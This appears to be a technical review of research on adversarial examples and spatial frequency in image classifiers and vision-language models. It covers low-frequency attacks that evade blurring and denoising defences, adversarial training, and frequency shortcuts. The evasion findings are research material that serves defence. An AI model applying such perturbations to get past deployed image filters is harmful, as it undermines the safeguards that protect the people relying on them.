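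With a squared response, the final weight on the square is inversely proportional to the wave's variance, so the slope with respect to the pixels is still inversely proportional to the wave's amplitude, as in the linear case. But with a fixed kernel on raw pixels, learning speed now depends on the square of the variance. A wave with a thousandth of the power would take about a million times as long to learn, compared with a thousand times in the linear case. Practical networks learn fine textures much faster than this, presumably because they build filters that amplify them.

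Nonlinearity also makes a robust solution possible. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a network with a hidden layer can keep its output constant around each training image and still give different images different outputs, which a linear model cannot do. Ordinary training does not require the network to do this. When they used adversarial training on a digit classifier, its error under the fast gradient sign attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

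## 2021–2026: whether adversarial perturbations are high-frequency

A classifier is easy to attack along directions in which its training images vary little, and in photographs most of those directions are high-frequency patterns. For several years, many researchers held the simpler view that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise. If that were true, blurring the image would be a simple defence.

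### Why blurring seemed to work

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, trace the belief that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency to two observations. People cannot see the perturbations, so researchers assumed they must consist of fine detail. Early defences that blurred an image or compressed it as a JPEG before classifying it also had some success, and both methods mainly discard high frequencies. JPEG compression does this by splitting the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, writing each block as a sum of 64 cosine patterns and rounding the patterns' strengths, usually most coarsely for the finest patterns.

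The success of these filters is only weak evidence that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency. A filter that deletes the top octave removes little of a photograph but most of any perturbation that is spread evenly over the spectrum, as white noise is. Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021) found in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* that perturbations made for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network were spread fairly evenly over the spectrum. Such perturbations have a much larger share of their energy at high frequencies than photographs do, but they don't favour high frequencies over low ones.

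Maiya and colleagues add that nobody could run the opposite test of deleting low frequencies, because these contain much of the information about the label and deleting them ruins accuracy with or without an attack. They also point out that most of the supporting experiments used CIFAR-10, and that the same defences looked doubtful on larger images.

### Attacks confined to low frequencies

An attacker who expects an image to be blurred can put the perturbation in the low frequencies, which blurring does not remove. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) reported successful attacks that changed only these frequencies. With this restriction, an attacker who could see only the classifier's outputs needed fewer queries. But any restriction leaves fewer perturbations to search, so the improvement might have had nothing to do with frequency.

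Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested whether low-frequency attacks succeed because of the frequencies they use or because they search a smaller space. They wrote each perturbation of a 299-pixel ImageNet photograph as a sum of cosine waves and let the attack use only some of them. One version used the 128 by 128 waves of lowest frequency, 18% of the total, and the others used the same number of high-frequency, middle-frequency or randomly chosen waves. The low-frequency attack beat the other three in every setting, so the size of the search space does not explain its advantage.

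Sharma and colleagues mainly attacked defences from a 2017 competition. The four best defences each altered the image before passing it to a group of classifiers, and all four groups included the same adversarially trained network. The winner used a trained denoiser, and the others used random resizing and padding, geometric distortions, or median smoothing. Sharma and colleagues put each of these steps in front of the shared network. Low-frequency perturbations got past each of the four far more often than unrestricted ones did. Against the winning denoiser, they succeeded as often as they did without it.

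Unrestricted perturbations worked better than low-frequency ones against undefended networks. The defended networks were about as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as the undefended ones. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the defences had reduced vulnerability mainly outside the low frequencies. They leave open whether low-frequency perturbations are harder to defend against or whether adversarial training produces too few of them to learn from.

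Restricting perturbations to low frequencies weakened the attack on CIFAR-10 but did not stop it. With an l∞ bound of 8/255, unrestricted perturbations succeeded on 54.6% of images against an adversarially trained network. Perturbations made of only the lowest 4 by 4 waves, 16 of the 1,024 available, succeeded on 26.5%, about twice the 12.9% that the network misclassifies without any attack.

The low-frequency perturbations on ImageNet were visible at the competition's bound of 16/255, although people could still recognise the objects. Maiya and colleagues later described such perturbations as imperceptible on larger images, but they used a bound of only 4/255 on those images.

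### The same network on three datasets

Maiya and colleagues tested whether the dataset determines which frequencies are vulnerable. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on each of CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and ImageNet. They used the 64 cosine patterns of an 8 by 8 block as their scale of frequency, from 0 for the coarsest to 63 for the finest. To confine an attack to a set of patterns, they transformed the loss gradient, set all other patterns to zero, and transformed back:

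$$\delta_f=\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\Big(D^{-1}\big(M\odot D(\nabla_x L)\big)\Big)$$

Here D is the cosine transform, M is a mask of ones and zeros, and α is the step size. Taking the sign adds some power at frequencies the mask removed, so these l∞ attacks are only approximately confined to the chosen frequencies. The l2 version does not have this problem.

With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the higher frequencies in a perturbation had the most effect on the network's top score, and adversarial training shifted this effect to lower frequencies. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, low to middle frequencies had the most effect even before adversarial training. Attacks on one frequency at a time gave similar results. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked best against the ordinary network and low-frequency attacks worked best against the adversarially trained one. On the other two datasets,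 adversarial training reduced vulnerability across the spectrum without reversing the trend. The common claim that adversarial training moves a network from high to low frequencies therefore describes CIFAR-10 better than photographs in general.

The datasets also differed in how much the networks needed low frequencies in training. The group trained networks on images with randomly chosen patterns deleted from one quarter of the scale, then tested them on intact images. They trained 36 networks per dataset, using four bands and nine deletion rates. Deleting 90% of the lowest band (patterns 0 to 15) reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Deleting nearly all of the highest band had little or no effect except on CIFAR-10.

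Part of this difference may come from scale. A block is 8 pixels wide in every dataset, so it covers a quarter of the width of a CIFAR-10 image but only a twenty-eighth of the width of a 224-pixel photograph. Removing the lowest band leaves detail finer than roughly 7 cycles per image in CIFAR-10 and roughly 50 in ImageNet, so the ImageNet network had to learn from much finer detail relative to the object. But image size can't explain the whole difference, because the group saw the same preference for lower frequencies after shrinking the larger photographs.

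Adversarial training also works when it is limited to one frequency band. Maiya and colleagues trained 64 networks per dataset, each on perturbations at a single frequency, and every network resisted attacks at the frequency it had trained on. This held for low frequencies too, although Yin and colleagues had found that training with fog-like noise made networks perform worse in fog. Networks trained on middle or high frequencies resisted a fairly wide range of attacks, while those trained on low frequencies resisted a narrower one.

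To see how this affects accuracy, they mixed the two halves of the spectrum in each training perturbation:

$$\delta=\lambda\,\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\text{low}})+(1-\lambda)\,\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\text{high}})$$

On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, raising λ made the network more robust but less accurate on clean images, except that robustness on ImageNet dropped sharply at λ = 0.9. On CIFAR-10, robustness first rose, then fell steeply, because a high λ leaves out the frequencies that attacks on CIFAR-10 use most.

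### A penalty that helped on one dataset

Bernhard and colleagues asked whether training a network to rely on coarse content makes it robust. They added two terms to the usual loss:

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda_1\|f(x)-f(x^{\text{low}})\|_2^2+\lambda_2\|f(x)-f(x^{\text{high}})\|_2^2$$

Here f(x) is the list of class scores, $x^{\text{low}}$ is a blurred copy of the image, and $x^{\text{high}}$ is a high-passed copy. The first penalty pushes the network to give the image and its blurred copy the same scores, and the second does the same for the high-passed copy. They tried several cutoffs on photographs of house numbers, on CIFAR-10 and on Small ImageNet, their own set of 224-pixel photographs in ten broad classes. The table shows the best accuracy under an l∞ attack of 0.03.

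| Penalty | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | Small ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One penalty, low-pass or high-pass | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| Both penalties | 30% | 12% | 36% |

The 41% came from the low-pass penalty. Bernhard and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. House numbers are legible from low frequencies alone, and a network trained on them in the ordinary way is insensitive to high-frequency noise. In the other two datasets, useful information is spread across the whole frequency spectrum.

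The penalty can fail completely, probably because it limits only the network's response to the detail that the blur removes. A perturbation that survives the blur changes the image and its blurred copy alike, so the penalty does not protect against it. The 0% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 therefore indicates that the low frequencies contain enough fragile features for an attack to succeed. When the group also removed high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 images themselves, accuracy under attack rose only to 11%.

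High frequencies alone were not enough for an efficient attack either. The group made perturbations for networks trained on high-passed images and tested them on an ordinary network. The more low frequencies the filter removed, the less often these perturbations worked, and on Small ImageNet they transferred poorly even with a mild filter.

These results only partly match those of Maiya and colleagues. Both groups found that the dataset matters, but CIFAR-10 differed from ImageNet in Maiya and colleagues' study and resembled Small ImageNet in Bernhard and colleagues'. Bernhard and colleagues also used a different network for each dataset, so some of the differences in their table may come from the networks.

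Combining the penalties with adversarial training helped modestly. On CIFAR-10, adding a high-pass penalty raised accuracy under attack from 55% to 60% without lowering clean accuracy, although the same penalty had not helped on its own. On images of house numbers, adding both penalties raised accuracy under attack from 54% to 66%, while clean accuracy fell from 93% to 92%.

### Small filters and high frequencies

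In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) proposed that the architecture is also responsible. A journal version, *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024), added more datasets and ImageNet classifiers.

They started from a theorem about linear networks that Gunasekar and colleagues proved in 2018. However many layers a linear network has, each of its outputs is a weighted sum of the pixels. Call the weights β and their Fourier transform β̂. Many choices of β can fit the training images, and the architecture affects which one gradient descent finds. With fully connected layers, training tends towards the β with the smallest l2 norm. With L layers and convolutional filters as wide as the image, it tends towards the smallest value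 of

$$\|\hat\beta\|_{2/L}=\Big(\sum_k|\hat\beta_k|^{2/L}\Big)^{L/2}$$

For L = 2, this is the sum of the strengths of the waves in β. One wave of strength 1 scores 1, while a hundred waves of strength 0.1 have the same total power but score 10. Training therefore favours a β made of few waves, and this bias grows with more layers. But the theorem does not imply a bias towards high frequencies over low ones.

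To explain the high frequencies, the group turned to the small filters that practical networks use. By the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, a pattern confined to a few pixels must contain a wide range of frequencies. Take a filter that averages three neighbouring pixels in a row. It multiplies a wave of frequency f, in cycles per pixel, by

$$\frac{1+2\cos 2\pi f}{3}$$

This is 1 for a uniform area and −1/3 for the finest possible stripes, so even a blurring filter lets through a third of their amplitude.

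The group states a theorem that smaller filters move the power of β towards high frequencies. The proof fails when a network applies several filters in a row, so the case for small filters depends on the experiments. The proof assumes that the combined filter's low-frequency share of power cannot exceed the product of the separate filters' shares. A three-pixel average has 92.4% of its power in the lower half of the frequencies, so under this assumption two in a row would have at most 85.5%. They have 99.1%, because averaging twice blurs more than averaging once.

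The experiments compared linear and nonlinear versions of four designs on CIFAR-10 and other datasets: fully connected networks, convolutional networks with full-width filters, convolutional networks with small filters, and "locally connected" networks, which also have small filters but use separate weights at each position in the image. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers, small shared filters gave perturbations with more of their power at high frequencies than the other designs did. Enlarging the filters from 3 to 32 pixels on greyscale CIFAR-10 steadily reduced the high-frequency share of β, and the effect was stronger with three hidden layers than with one.

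In another test, they hid a faint pattern in every CIFAR-10 image, different for each class and confined to one band of frequencies. A network that found the pattern could classify every test image correctly. All the linear networks found the pattern when it was at low frequencies. The table shows their accuracy when the pattern was at middle or high frequencies. Without any hidden pattern, most scored about 41%.

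| Design | Middle, 1 hidden layer | Middle, 3 hidden layers | High, 1 hidden layer | High, 3 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shared filters | 50.0% | 94.2% | 53.6% | 98.5% |
| Small unshared filters | 44.4% | 47.4% | 46.2% | 54.7% |
| Full-width filters | 41.0% | 39.8% | 41.4% | 41.0% |
| Fully connected | 41.5% | 46.4% | 41.4% | 41.2% |

A fully connected linear network can represent any weighted sum of the pixels, including one that detects the hidden high-frequency pattern. It missed the pattern because training did not arrive at those weights. A plausible reason, based on the linear theory of learning speed, is that the pattern adds little variance, so a fully connected network would need a very long time to learn it. In a convolutional network, adjusting one shared filter can amplify the same frequencies everywhere in the image. The group did not measure learning speed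 here, so this explanation remains a guess.

Changing the architecture moved the perturbations to other frequencies but did not make the networks more robust to attack. With an l∞ bound of 8/255, the attack succeeded on 99.7% to 100% of images for each of the 18 CIFAR-10 networks that Ortega Caro and colleagues list.

They also attacked an 18-layer ResNet repeatedly while it trained on CIFAR-10. Early perturbations were mostly low-frequency and had to be relatively large. As training continued, the perturbations moved to higher frequencies and became smaller, as the linear formula predicts.

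### How data and architecture combine

The two explanations are compatible because Maiya and colleagues varied the data and kept the network fixed, while Caro and colleagues did the reverse. Maiya and colleagues repeated their gradient measurements with VGG-16, but it is also convolutional, so they could not have detected an effect of convolution. Caro and colleagues' results also show that the data matter, because small filters had no such effect on MNIST, whose digits contain little useful fine detail.

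A reasonable reading is that the dataset determines which fine patterns predict the label and how strong they are, while the architecture affects which of them a network learns in limited training time. On this reading, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet can be most sensitive to low and middle frequencies, as Maiya and colleagues found, and still be more sensitive to high frequencies than a transformer trained on the same photographs.

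Caro and colleagues did find this difference between ImageNet classifiers. The frequency below which half of a perturbation's power lies was highest for convolutional networks, lowest for vision transformers and in between for hybrids. Transformers with larger patches had lower-frequency perturbations. Transformers use the same weights to turn every patch into a list of numbers, so this step is a convolution with patch-sized filters. In the 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10, giving each patch its own weights lowered the frequencies further.

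### Transformers and vision-language models

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, compared convolutional networks and transformers by filtering adversarial images. They made the perturbations in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, then blurred both the attacked and the clean images and gradually let higher frequencies back in.

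Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 classified attacked and clean images almost equally well when the images were heavily blurred. As the blur was reduced, accuracy on attacked images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero, while accuracy on clean images kept rising. For transformers, the two accuracies already differed by 10 to 20 percentage points at low frequencies, and the gap widened sooner. Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks on convolutional networks act mainly through middle and high frequencies, and attacks on transformers through low and middle ones. Low and middle frequencies also mattered more in adversarially trained convolutional networks than in ordinary ones.

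This method shows which frequencies make an unrestricted attack effective, but does not test how well an attack restricted to particular frequencies could work. Chen and colleagues suggest that filtering out the middle and high frequencies can protect convolutional networks, but they did not design their attacks to account for the filter. Sharma and colleagues had already shown that low-frequency perturbations easily get past defences that alter the image before the network processes it.

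In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) attacked vision-language models that answer multiple-choice questions about images, with perturbations bounded at 8/255. The attacks succeeded more than 79% of the time whether they could use all frequencies, only low ones or only high ones. Since success rates were high in all three cases, the fairly large bound could be hiding differences between bands that a smaller one would reveal.

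Random noise gave a similar result, with high-frequency noise changing the models' answers as often as low-frequency noise did. When Wani and colleagues removed frequencies step by step, the models' preference for their chosen answer over the runner-up shrank gradually, without a sharp drop at any band. They infer that these models combine coarse and fine information instead of depending on one band.

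### Spectra of robust models

Researchers can also study frequency by looking at the images that a network accepts as members of a class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and changed the pixels until a network assigned the image to a chosen class with at least 90% confidence. They repeated this many times and calculated the variances λ of the resulting images along their principal components. The participation ratio summarises how evenly the variance is spread:

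$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

This measure equals 1 if all the variance lies along one component and 3,072, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, if every component has the same variance. Real CIFAR-10 images of one class score about 10. The images that a standard network accepted scored about 3,060, which means that the variances typically differ from their average by only about 6%, so the spectrum is almost flat.

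The random starting images probably account for much of this flatness. Uniform noise has a flat spectrum, and an ordinary network may need only a small change to become confident, so most of the noise remains. A test on CLIP also suggests this, since images that matched a nonsense caption scored as high as those that matched "a photo of a bedroom". The experiment does show that an ordinary network will confidently accept images that look nothing like photographs.

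The group argues that these sets of images fill so much of the space that every image lies close to one of them. They support this with a simplified model in which the accepted images form an ellipsoid. As its dimension rises from low to full, the average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to 50. That is still a distance of about 7, whereas the usual CIFAR-10 bound allows at most 1.74, so the model explains the trend but not how small real perturbations are.

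Among 18 networks, those that were more accurate under attack accepted images with a lower participation ratio. A lower ratio means a less even spectrum, so in this respect the images that robust networks accept are closer to photographs. The ratio alone does not show which frequencies gained variance. Salvatore and colleagues stress that the images accepted by even the most robust networks remain far from natural images, except in a few classes.

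A preference for low frequencies does not by itself make a network robust. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, trained a simple classifier on the internal features of a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. When they attacked the classifier, the perturbations had relatively little high-frequency content, as with adversarially trained networks but not standard ones. But the classifier resisted only small perturbations and still needed adversarial training to compete with robust networks.

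### Current robust accuracy

Huang and colleagues then used the diffusion model's features to improve adversarial training. They trained the classifier on perturbed real and synthetic images, and also trained its internal features to resemble the diffusion model's. The table gives their best results under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks.

| Dataset | l∞ bound | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
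|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Vision transformer | 95.1% | 72.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | Vision transformer | 70.0% | 37.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | ConvNeXt (convolutional) | 76.3% | 56.4% |

Most recent progress on CIFAR-10 came from synthetic images, larger networks and longer training. Without synthetic images, a 34-layer convolutional network reached 55.3% accuracy under attack, and the diffusion features raised this to 57.7%. With 50 million synthetic images, a vision transformer reached 71.3% without the features and 72.0% with them.

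Huang and colleagues also tried replacing the diffusion model with a network of the same design trained to classify noisy images. Using its features made classifiers more sensitive to middle and high frequencies. A 28-layer network trained with a million synthetic images had an accuracy under attack of 64.1% with the diffusion model's features, 62.6% with the replacement's features, and 63.4% with neither.

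## 2021–2026: which frequency bands trained classifiers depend on

To find out which spatial frequencies a classifier depends on, researchers filter ordinary test images and count how many it still classifies correctly. Attacks don't necessarily show this, because an attacker searches for the change that does the most damage, and a classifier may be weakest at frequencies it doesn't normally use.

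### Removing, keeping and searching

The simplest test removes one band from the test images and measures the loss of accuracy. The opposite test keeps one band and removes everything else. A more elaborate method searches for the smallest set of waves that lets a network recognise a class. (Adding noise to one band at a time is another option, borrowed from research on human vision.)

All of these methods can mislead. If two bands contain the same information, a network that uses both loses no accuracy when either is removed, so both look unimportant. Removing a band can also exaggerate the network's dependence on it, because the filtered photograph looks unlike anything in the training set, and the network may fail for that reason rather than for lack of information. Keeping only one band makes the image even less like the training images. A search can find waves that make the network give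 the same answer whatever the image shows.

Retraining on filtered images is a partial check. In *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested a MobileNet, a small convolutional network, on filtered ImageNet photographs, then trained new copies from scratch on photographs with the same filters. Without a filter, the network scores about 73%.

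| Waves kept (cycles per image) | Trained on ordinary photographs | Trained on filtered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65 | 63.1% | 72.1% |
| Below 25 | 29.3% | 66.5% |
| Below 10 | 4.6% | 52.0% |
| Above 5 | 57.1% | 72.5% |
| Above 10 | 39.4% | 72.1% |
| Above 25 | 4.3% | 70.6% |
| Above 65 | 0.4% | 65.2% |

Removing everything below 25 cycles eliminated almost all of the ordinary network's accuracy, but a network trained on such images lost less than 3 points. The finer waves can therefore replace nearly all the information in the coarse ones. The ordinary network may have failed because it had learned to rely on the coarse waves anyway, or because the filtered images were unfamiliar, and this comparison can't show which. Zhang and colleagues favour the first explanation and describe low frequencies as the basis on which ordinary networks use higher ones.

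They also trained networks on single bands 15 cycles wide. Networks trained on each of the eight bands between 0 and 120 cycles reached 53% to 60% accuracy, so they see no essential difference between bands. But the band from 90 to 105 cycles contains 13 times as many waves as the band from 0 to 15, so on average each coarse wave is far more informative.

### Bands of equal energy

Boundaries between bands are hard to choose, because a wide or strong band will naturally seem important. In *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021) divided the spectrum, excluding frequency zero (the average brightness), into bands of equal energy, based on the average spectrum of each test set. They used five bands for the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10 and of house numbers, and ten for two sets of 160-pixel images, one of animals from ImageNet and one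 of faces. Then they trained three families of convolutional networks on ordinary images and removed one band at a time from the test images.

The results depended mainly on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, removing the third or fourth of the five bands did more harm than removing the lower ones. On house numbers, the second and third bands mattered most. On the larger images, the lower bands tended to matter most. Architecture changed the size of the losses but not the pattern, and depth made little difference.

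The bands have equal energy but unequal variance, because Abello and colleagues define a wave's energy as the size of its coefficient, not the size squared. In an ideal 1/f² image, the lowest band would contain about half of the variance, both with five bands in a 32-pixel image and with ten in a 160-pixel image. This imbalance may be why the lower bands mattered so much on the larger images. It also makes the CIFAR-10 result more striking, because the middle bands mattered most there despite containing much less variance.

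They also divided each loss of accuracy by the mean squared change that the filter made to the pixels. By this measure, the most important bands were always middle or high, though on the larger images this was because the change to the pixels shrank faster than the loss of accuracy. They found no clear evidence for or against a high-frequency bias and suggested that "mid-frequency" would be a better name for what they saw.

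### Fine detail that ordinary training leaves unused

Lin, Gao and Sang (2022), in *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification*, argue that classifiers use high frequencies much less than low and middle ones. They tested a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 images filtered to keep only the frequencies below or above a cutoff radius r in the spectrum. The network scored 95.4% on unfiltered images.

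They also trained a network on hybrid images, each combining the high frequencies of one image with the low frequencies of an image from another class. Each hybrid kept the label of the image that supplied the high frequencies, so the low frequencies did not indicate the label.

| Radius | Ordinary training, inside only | Ordinary training, outside only | Hybrid training, inside only | Hybrid training, outside only |
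|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.9% | 82.3% | 10.0% | 78.4% |
| 8 | 32.1% | 41.0% | 10.0% | 76.3% |
| 12 | 81.5% | 15.9% | 9.5% | 64.2% |
| 16 | 90.7% | 11.4% | 40.0% | 11.1% |

The waves between radius 8 and 12 made the largest difference to the ordinary network. Adding them to the coarser content raised its accuracy from 32% to 82%. With only the waves beyond radius 12, its accuracy was 16%, not far above guessing.

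How important the finest detail appears depends on the test. Removing all frequencies beyond radius 12 lowered accuracy by 14 points, although they hold only about an eighth of the variance of an ideal 1/f² image. Removing all frequencies inside radius 4, which hold more than half of the variance, lowered it by 13. The finest waves therefore matter a lot relative to their strength, but the network can hardly use them without the rest of the image.

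The hybrid network reached 64% on the waves beyond radius 12, so those waves contain plenty of information that ordinary training leaves unused. This result qualifies the claim of a high-frequency bias. Networks can learn to classify by faint detail alone, as the earlier experiments on high-passed training images showed, but they mostly don't need to when coarser information is available.

Lin and colleagues then tested whether networks make little use of fine detail because it is weak or because it predicts the label poorly. They strengthened the high frequencies of CIFAR-10 with trained filters, either shared by all classes or specific to each class. Networks trained on either version responded to high frequencies sooner than usual, judging by the spectrum of the loss gradient. But when tested only on frequencies beyond radius 12, accuracy was 15.5% with shared filters and 68.2% with class-specific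 ones, compared with 27.2% for ordinary images. A band's power affected when the network responded to it, but the band was useful for classification only if it had a consistent link with the label. The 68.2% reflects an artificial clue, however, because each class had its own filter. The 27.2% for ordinary images is also 11 points higher than in the table above, so these scores vary considerably between training runs.

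The gradient is a poor measure of how much a classifier uses each frequency. In ordinary training, the gradient's peak moved from low to high frequencies within about 20 epochs and stayed there for the remaining 180 or so, while accuracy improved slowly. The linear theory predicts large gradients along weak frequency components, because a weak input needs a large weight to affect the score.

### A few waves are enough for some classes

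Averages over a whole dataset hide large differences between classes. One network that Zhang and colleagues tested stayed above 70% accuracy on 115 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes when the images contained no detail finer than 30 cycles per image. But it labeled several kinds of spider as a single kind until finer detail was restored.

Classes also differ in their average spectra. In *Statistics of Natural Image Categories*, Torralba and Oliva (2003) reported that enclosed scenes follow the 1/f² law in all directions, while in open views the horizon strengthens the waves that vary from top to bottom. But the spectrum is only a rough guide to category. Using spectra alone, Koch, Denzler and Redies (2010), in *1/f2 Characteristics and Isotropy in the Fourier Power Spectra of Visual Art*, could only partly separate photographs of scenes, faces, plants and objects from each other and from artworks.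 In the 96 scenes of *The Temporal Dynamics of Scene Processing*, spatial frequency content differed between open and closed scenes but not between natural and man-made ones.

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, proposed that networks exploit such differences through "frequency shortcuts", small sets of waves that are enough to trigger a particular label. They first compared the spectra of ten ImageNet classes. For class c and wave (u, v), let $E_c(u,v)$ be the average amplitude. Their score counts how many other classes are weaker at that wave and subtracts the number that are stronger:

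$$A_c(u,v)=\sum_{c'\ne c}\operatorname{sign}\big(E_c(u,v)-E_{c'}(u,v)\big)$$

With ten classes, the score runs from −9 to 9. It ignores the size of each difference, so a class can score 9 even when every difference is tiny. Zebras scored high at middle and high frequencies, and hummingbirds scored low at almost all frequencies. Networks also learned these two classes earliest.

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues trained networks on four classes of artificial images. One class contained waves from a single frequency band, and the other three contained waves from three or four bands. The networks learned the single-band class first, whether its band was the lowest, the highest or in between. The researchers conclude that networks first learn whichever frequencies best distinguish the classes. But a network could also have recognised the single-band class by the bands it lacked, such as the coarse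 waves missing from the high-frequency version.

To find shortcuts in photographs, they deleted one wave at a time from the test images of one class and recorded how much the loss rose. They ranked the waves by this increase and kept the top 5% (1% or 10% in other versions). They then reduced the test images of all ten classes to those waves. They say there is a shortcut when the network still recognises most images of the original class and also gives that class's label to many images of other classes.

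| Network | Class | Waves kept | Images of the class recognised | Other images given its label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Siamese cat | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| ResNet-18 | Zebra | 5% | 80% | 12% |
| ResNet-18 | Container ship | 5% | 54% | 19% |
| ResNet-18 with stylised images | Siamese cat | 5% | 98% | 55% |
| ResNet-18 with AugMix | Container ship | 1% | 94% | 64% |
| VGG16 | Container ship | 5% | 70% | 42% |

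AugMix augments training data by blending several altered copies of each image. For most other classes, the first ResNet-18 correctly classified at most 14% of the filtered images.

The zebra shortcut corresponds to stripes, but the shortcut for Siamese cats used mainly low rather than high frequencies, because low frequencies are relatively strong in that class. Adding images with replaced textures to the training set strengthened the cat shortcut and weakened the zebra one. A vision transformer recognised 82% of the cats and 92% of the ships using waves selected for a convolutional network, so the effect occurs in more than one architecture.

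With 50 test images per class, the AugMix network recognised 47 ships but also labelled 288 other images as ships. It may use these waves as a cue for ships, or it may default to "container ship" when 99% of an image's waves are missing. The ordinary ResNet-18's result for Siamese cats, with 40 correct labels and 16 false ones, is more convincing evidence that a network uses the remaining waves as a cue.

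The group then tested the networks on drawings, paintings and toys from ten related classes. Horses replaced zebras, for instance, and fishing vessels replaced container ships. ResNet-18 averaged 37% on these images but classified only 2 of 70 horses as zebras, which the group attributes to the missing stripes. That test seems harsh, since horses are not zebras. Accuracy on fishing vessels was above average in five of the six networks. The group calls this an illusion of generalisation, because the new images still contained the shortcut's texture. They make the same claim for tabby cats, which replaced Siamese cats, but accuracy on these was above average in only one network, by less than half a percentage point.

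### The search extended to ImageNet

Deleting waves one at a time is slow and misses waves that matter only together. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, replaced this method with a random search in stages. The search divides the spectrum into large squares, keeps a random 60% of them and measures the loss for every class on the filtered images. After hundreds of trials, the next stage takes the best selections for each class, divides them into smaller squares and again keeps 60%. After six stages, about 5% of the spectrum remains. A full search of a ResNet-18 on ImageNet took about nine days, and they estimate that the older method would have taken almost a year.

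On the ten-class set, a classifier recognised 90% of the oxen and 88% of the airliners from the waves found by the new search alone, compared with 2% and 8% for the older method. The table gives the number of ImageNet classes, out of 1,000, for which a network recognised more than half of the images from the selected waves alone. CCT is a compact transformer that begins with convolutions.

| Network | 22% of spectrum kept | 13% kept | 8% kept | 5% kept |
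|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 642 | 381 | 111 | 22 |
| ResNet-50 | 782 | 457 | 174 | 33 |
| Vision transformer | 820 | 633 | 225 | 54 |
| CCT | 890 | 755 | 442 | 142 |

Images reduced to 22% of the spectrum still look much like the originals, so the results in the first column are hard to call shortcuts. With 5% of the spectrum, strong shortcuts were rare, and only one to three classes per network passed 90%.

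This study left out the count of false labels, which makes it harder to detect whether a network gives a label by default, regardless of the image. "Window screen" was the only class that ResNet-18 recognised more than 90% of the time in filtered images. It recognised 94% of the filtered window screens, up from 66% of the ordinary ones. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio take this to mean that the network relies mainly on the selected frequencies. However, keeping scattered patches of a spectrum leaves regular ripples across an image, and these may look like a screen whatever the photograph shows.

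Classifiers did better on classes with shortcuts than on other classes when tested on new photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet, on corrupted images and under the fast gradient sign attack. They did about equally well on both kinds of class when tested on sketches, and worse on the shortcut classes when tested on artworks, cartoons and toys. The researchers attribute this to most shortcuts being textures, which survive corruption but not redrawing.

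The shortcut classes may have done better on corrupted images partly because they were already easier on ordinary photographs. That can't explain why they did worse on artworks, so the artwork result is better evidence that the shortcuts matter. Shortcuts also don't necessarily stop a network from learning other things. CCT had by far the most shortcuts and was about as accurate as ResNet-50 on ordinary images, but it scored 57.7% on corrupted ones, compared with 48.9% for ResNet-50.

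### Texture-driven fields

In June 2026, Şirin, Hou and colleagues found in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* that networks depend more on low frequencies than on fine detail, even where fine detail defines the classes, as it does in tissue samples and fabrics. They studied microscope images of colorectal tissue, fabrics, ground surfaces, AI-generated pictures, galaxies and satellite images.

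They wrote each image as a sum of cosine patterns and grouped these into diagonals of increasing frequency. They removed one diagonal at a time from the test images to see which ones a network used, and retrained the network on images without that diagonal to see whether it would do better. They say a network has a low-frequency shortcut only if it depends mostly on the lowest diagonals and becomes more accurate when both training and test images lack them. This definition is stricter than earlier ones because it requires evidence that the shortcut reduces accuracy.

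Removing low frequencies raised ResNet-50's accuracy by up to 10% on images of tissue, fabrics and ground surfaces, and on AI-generated pictures. On tissue, accuracy rose from 84% to 88%. On CIFAR-10, it rose by only 0.6%. Accuracy fell by about 1% on satellite and galaxy images, so their low frequencies were not a shortcut by this definition.

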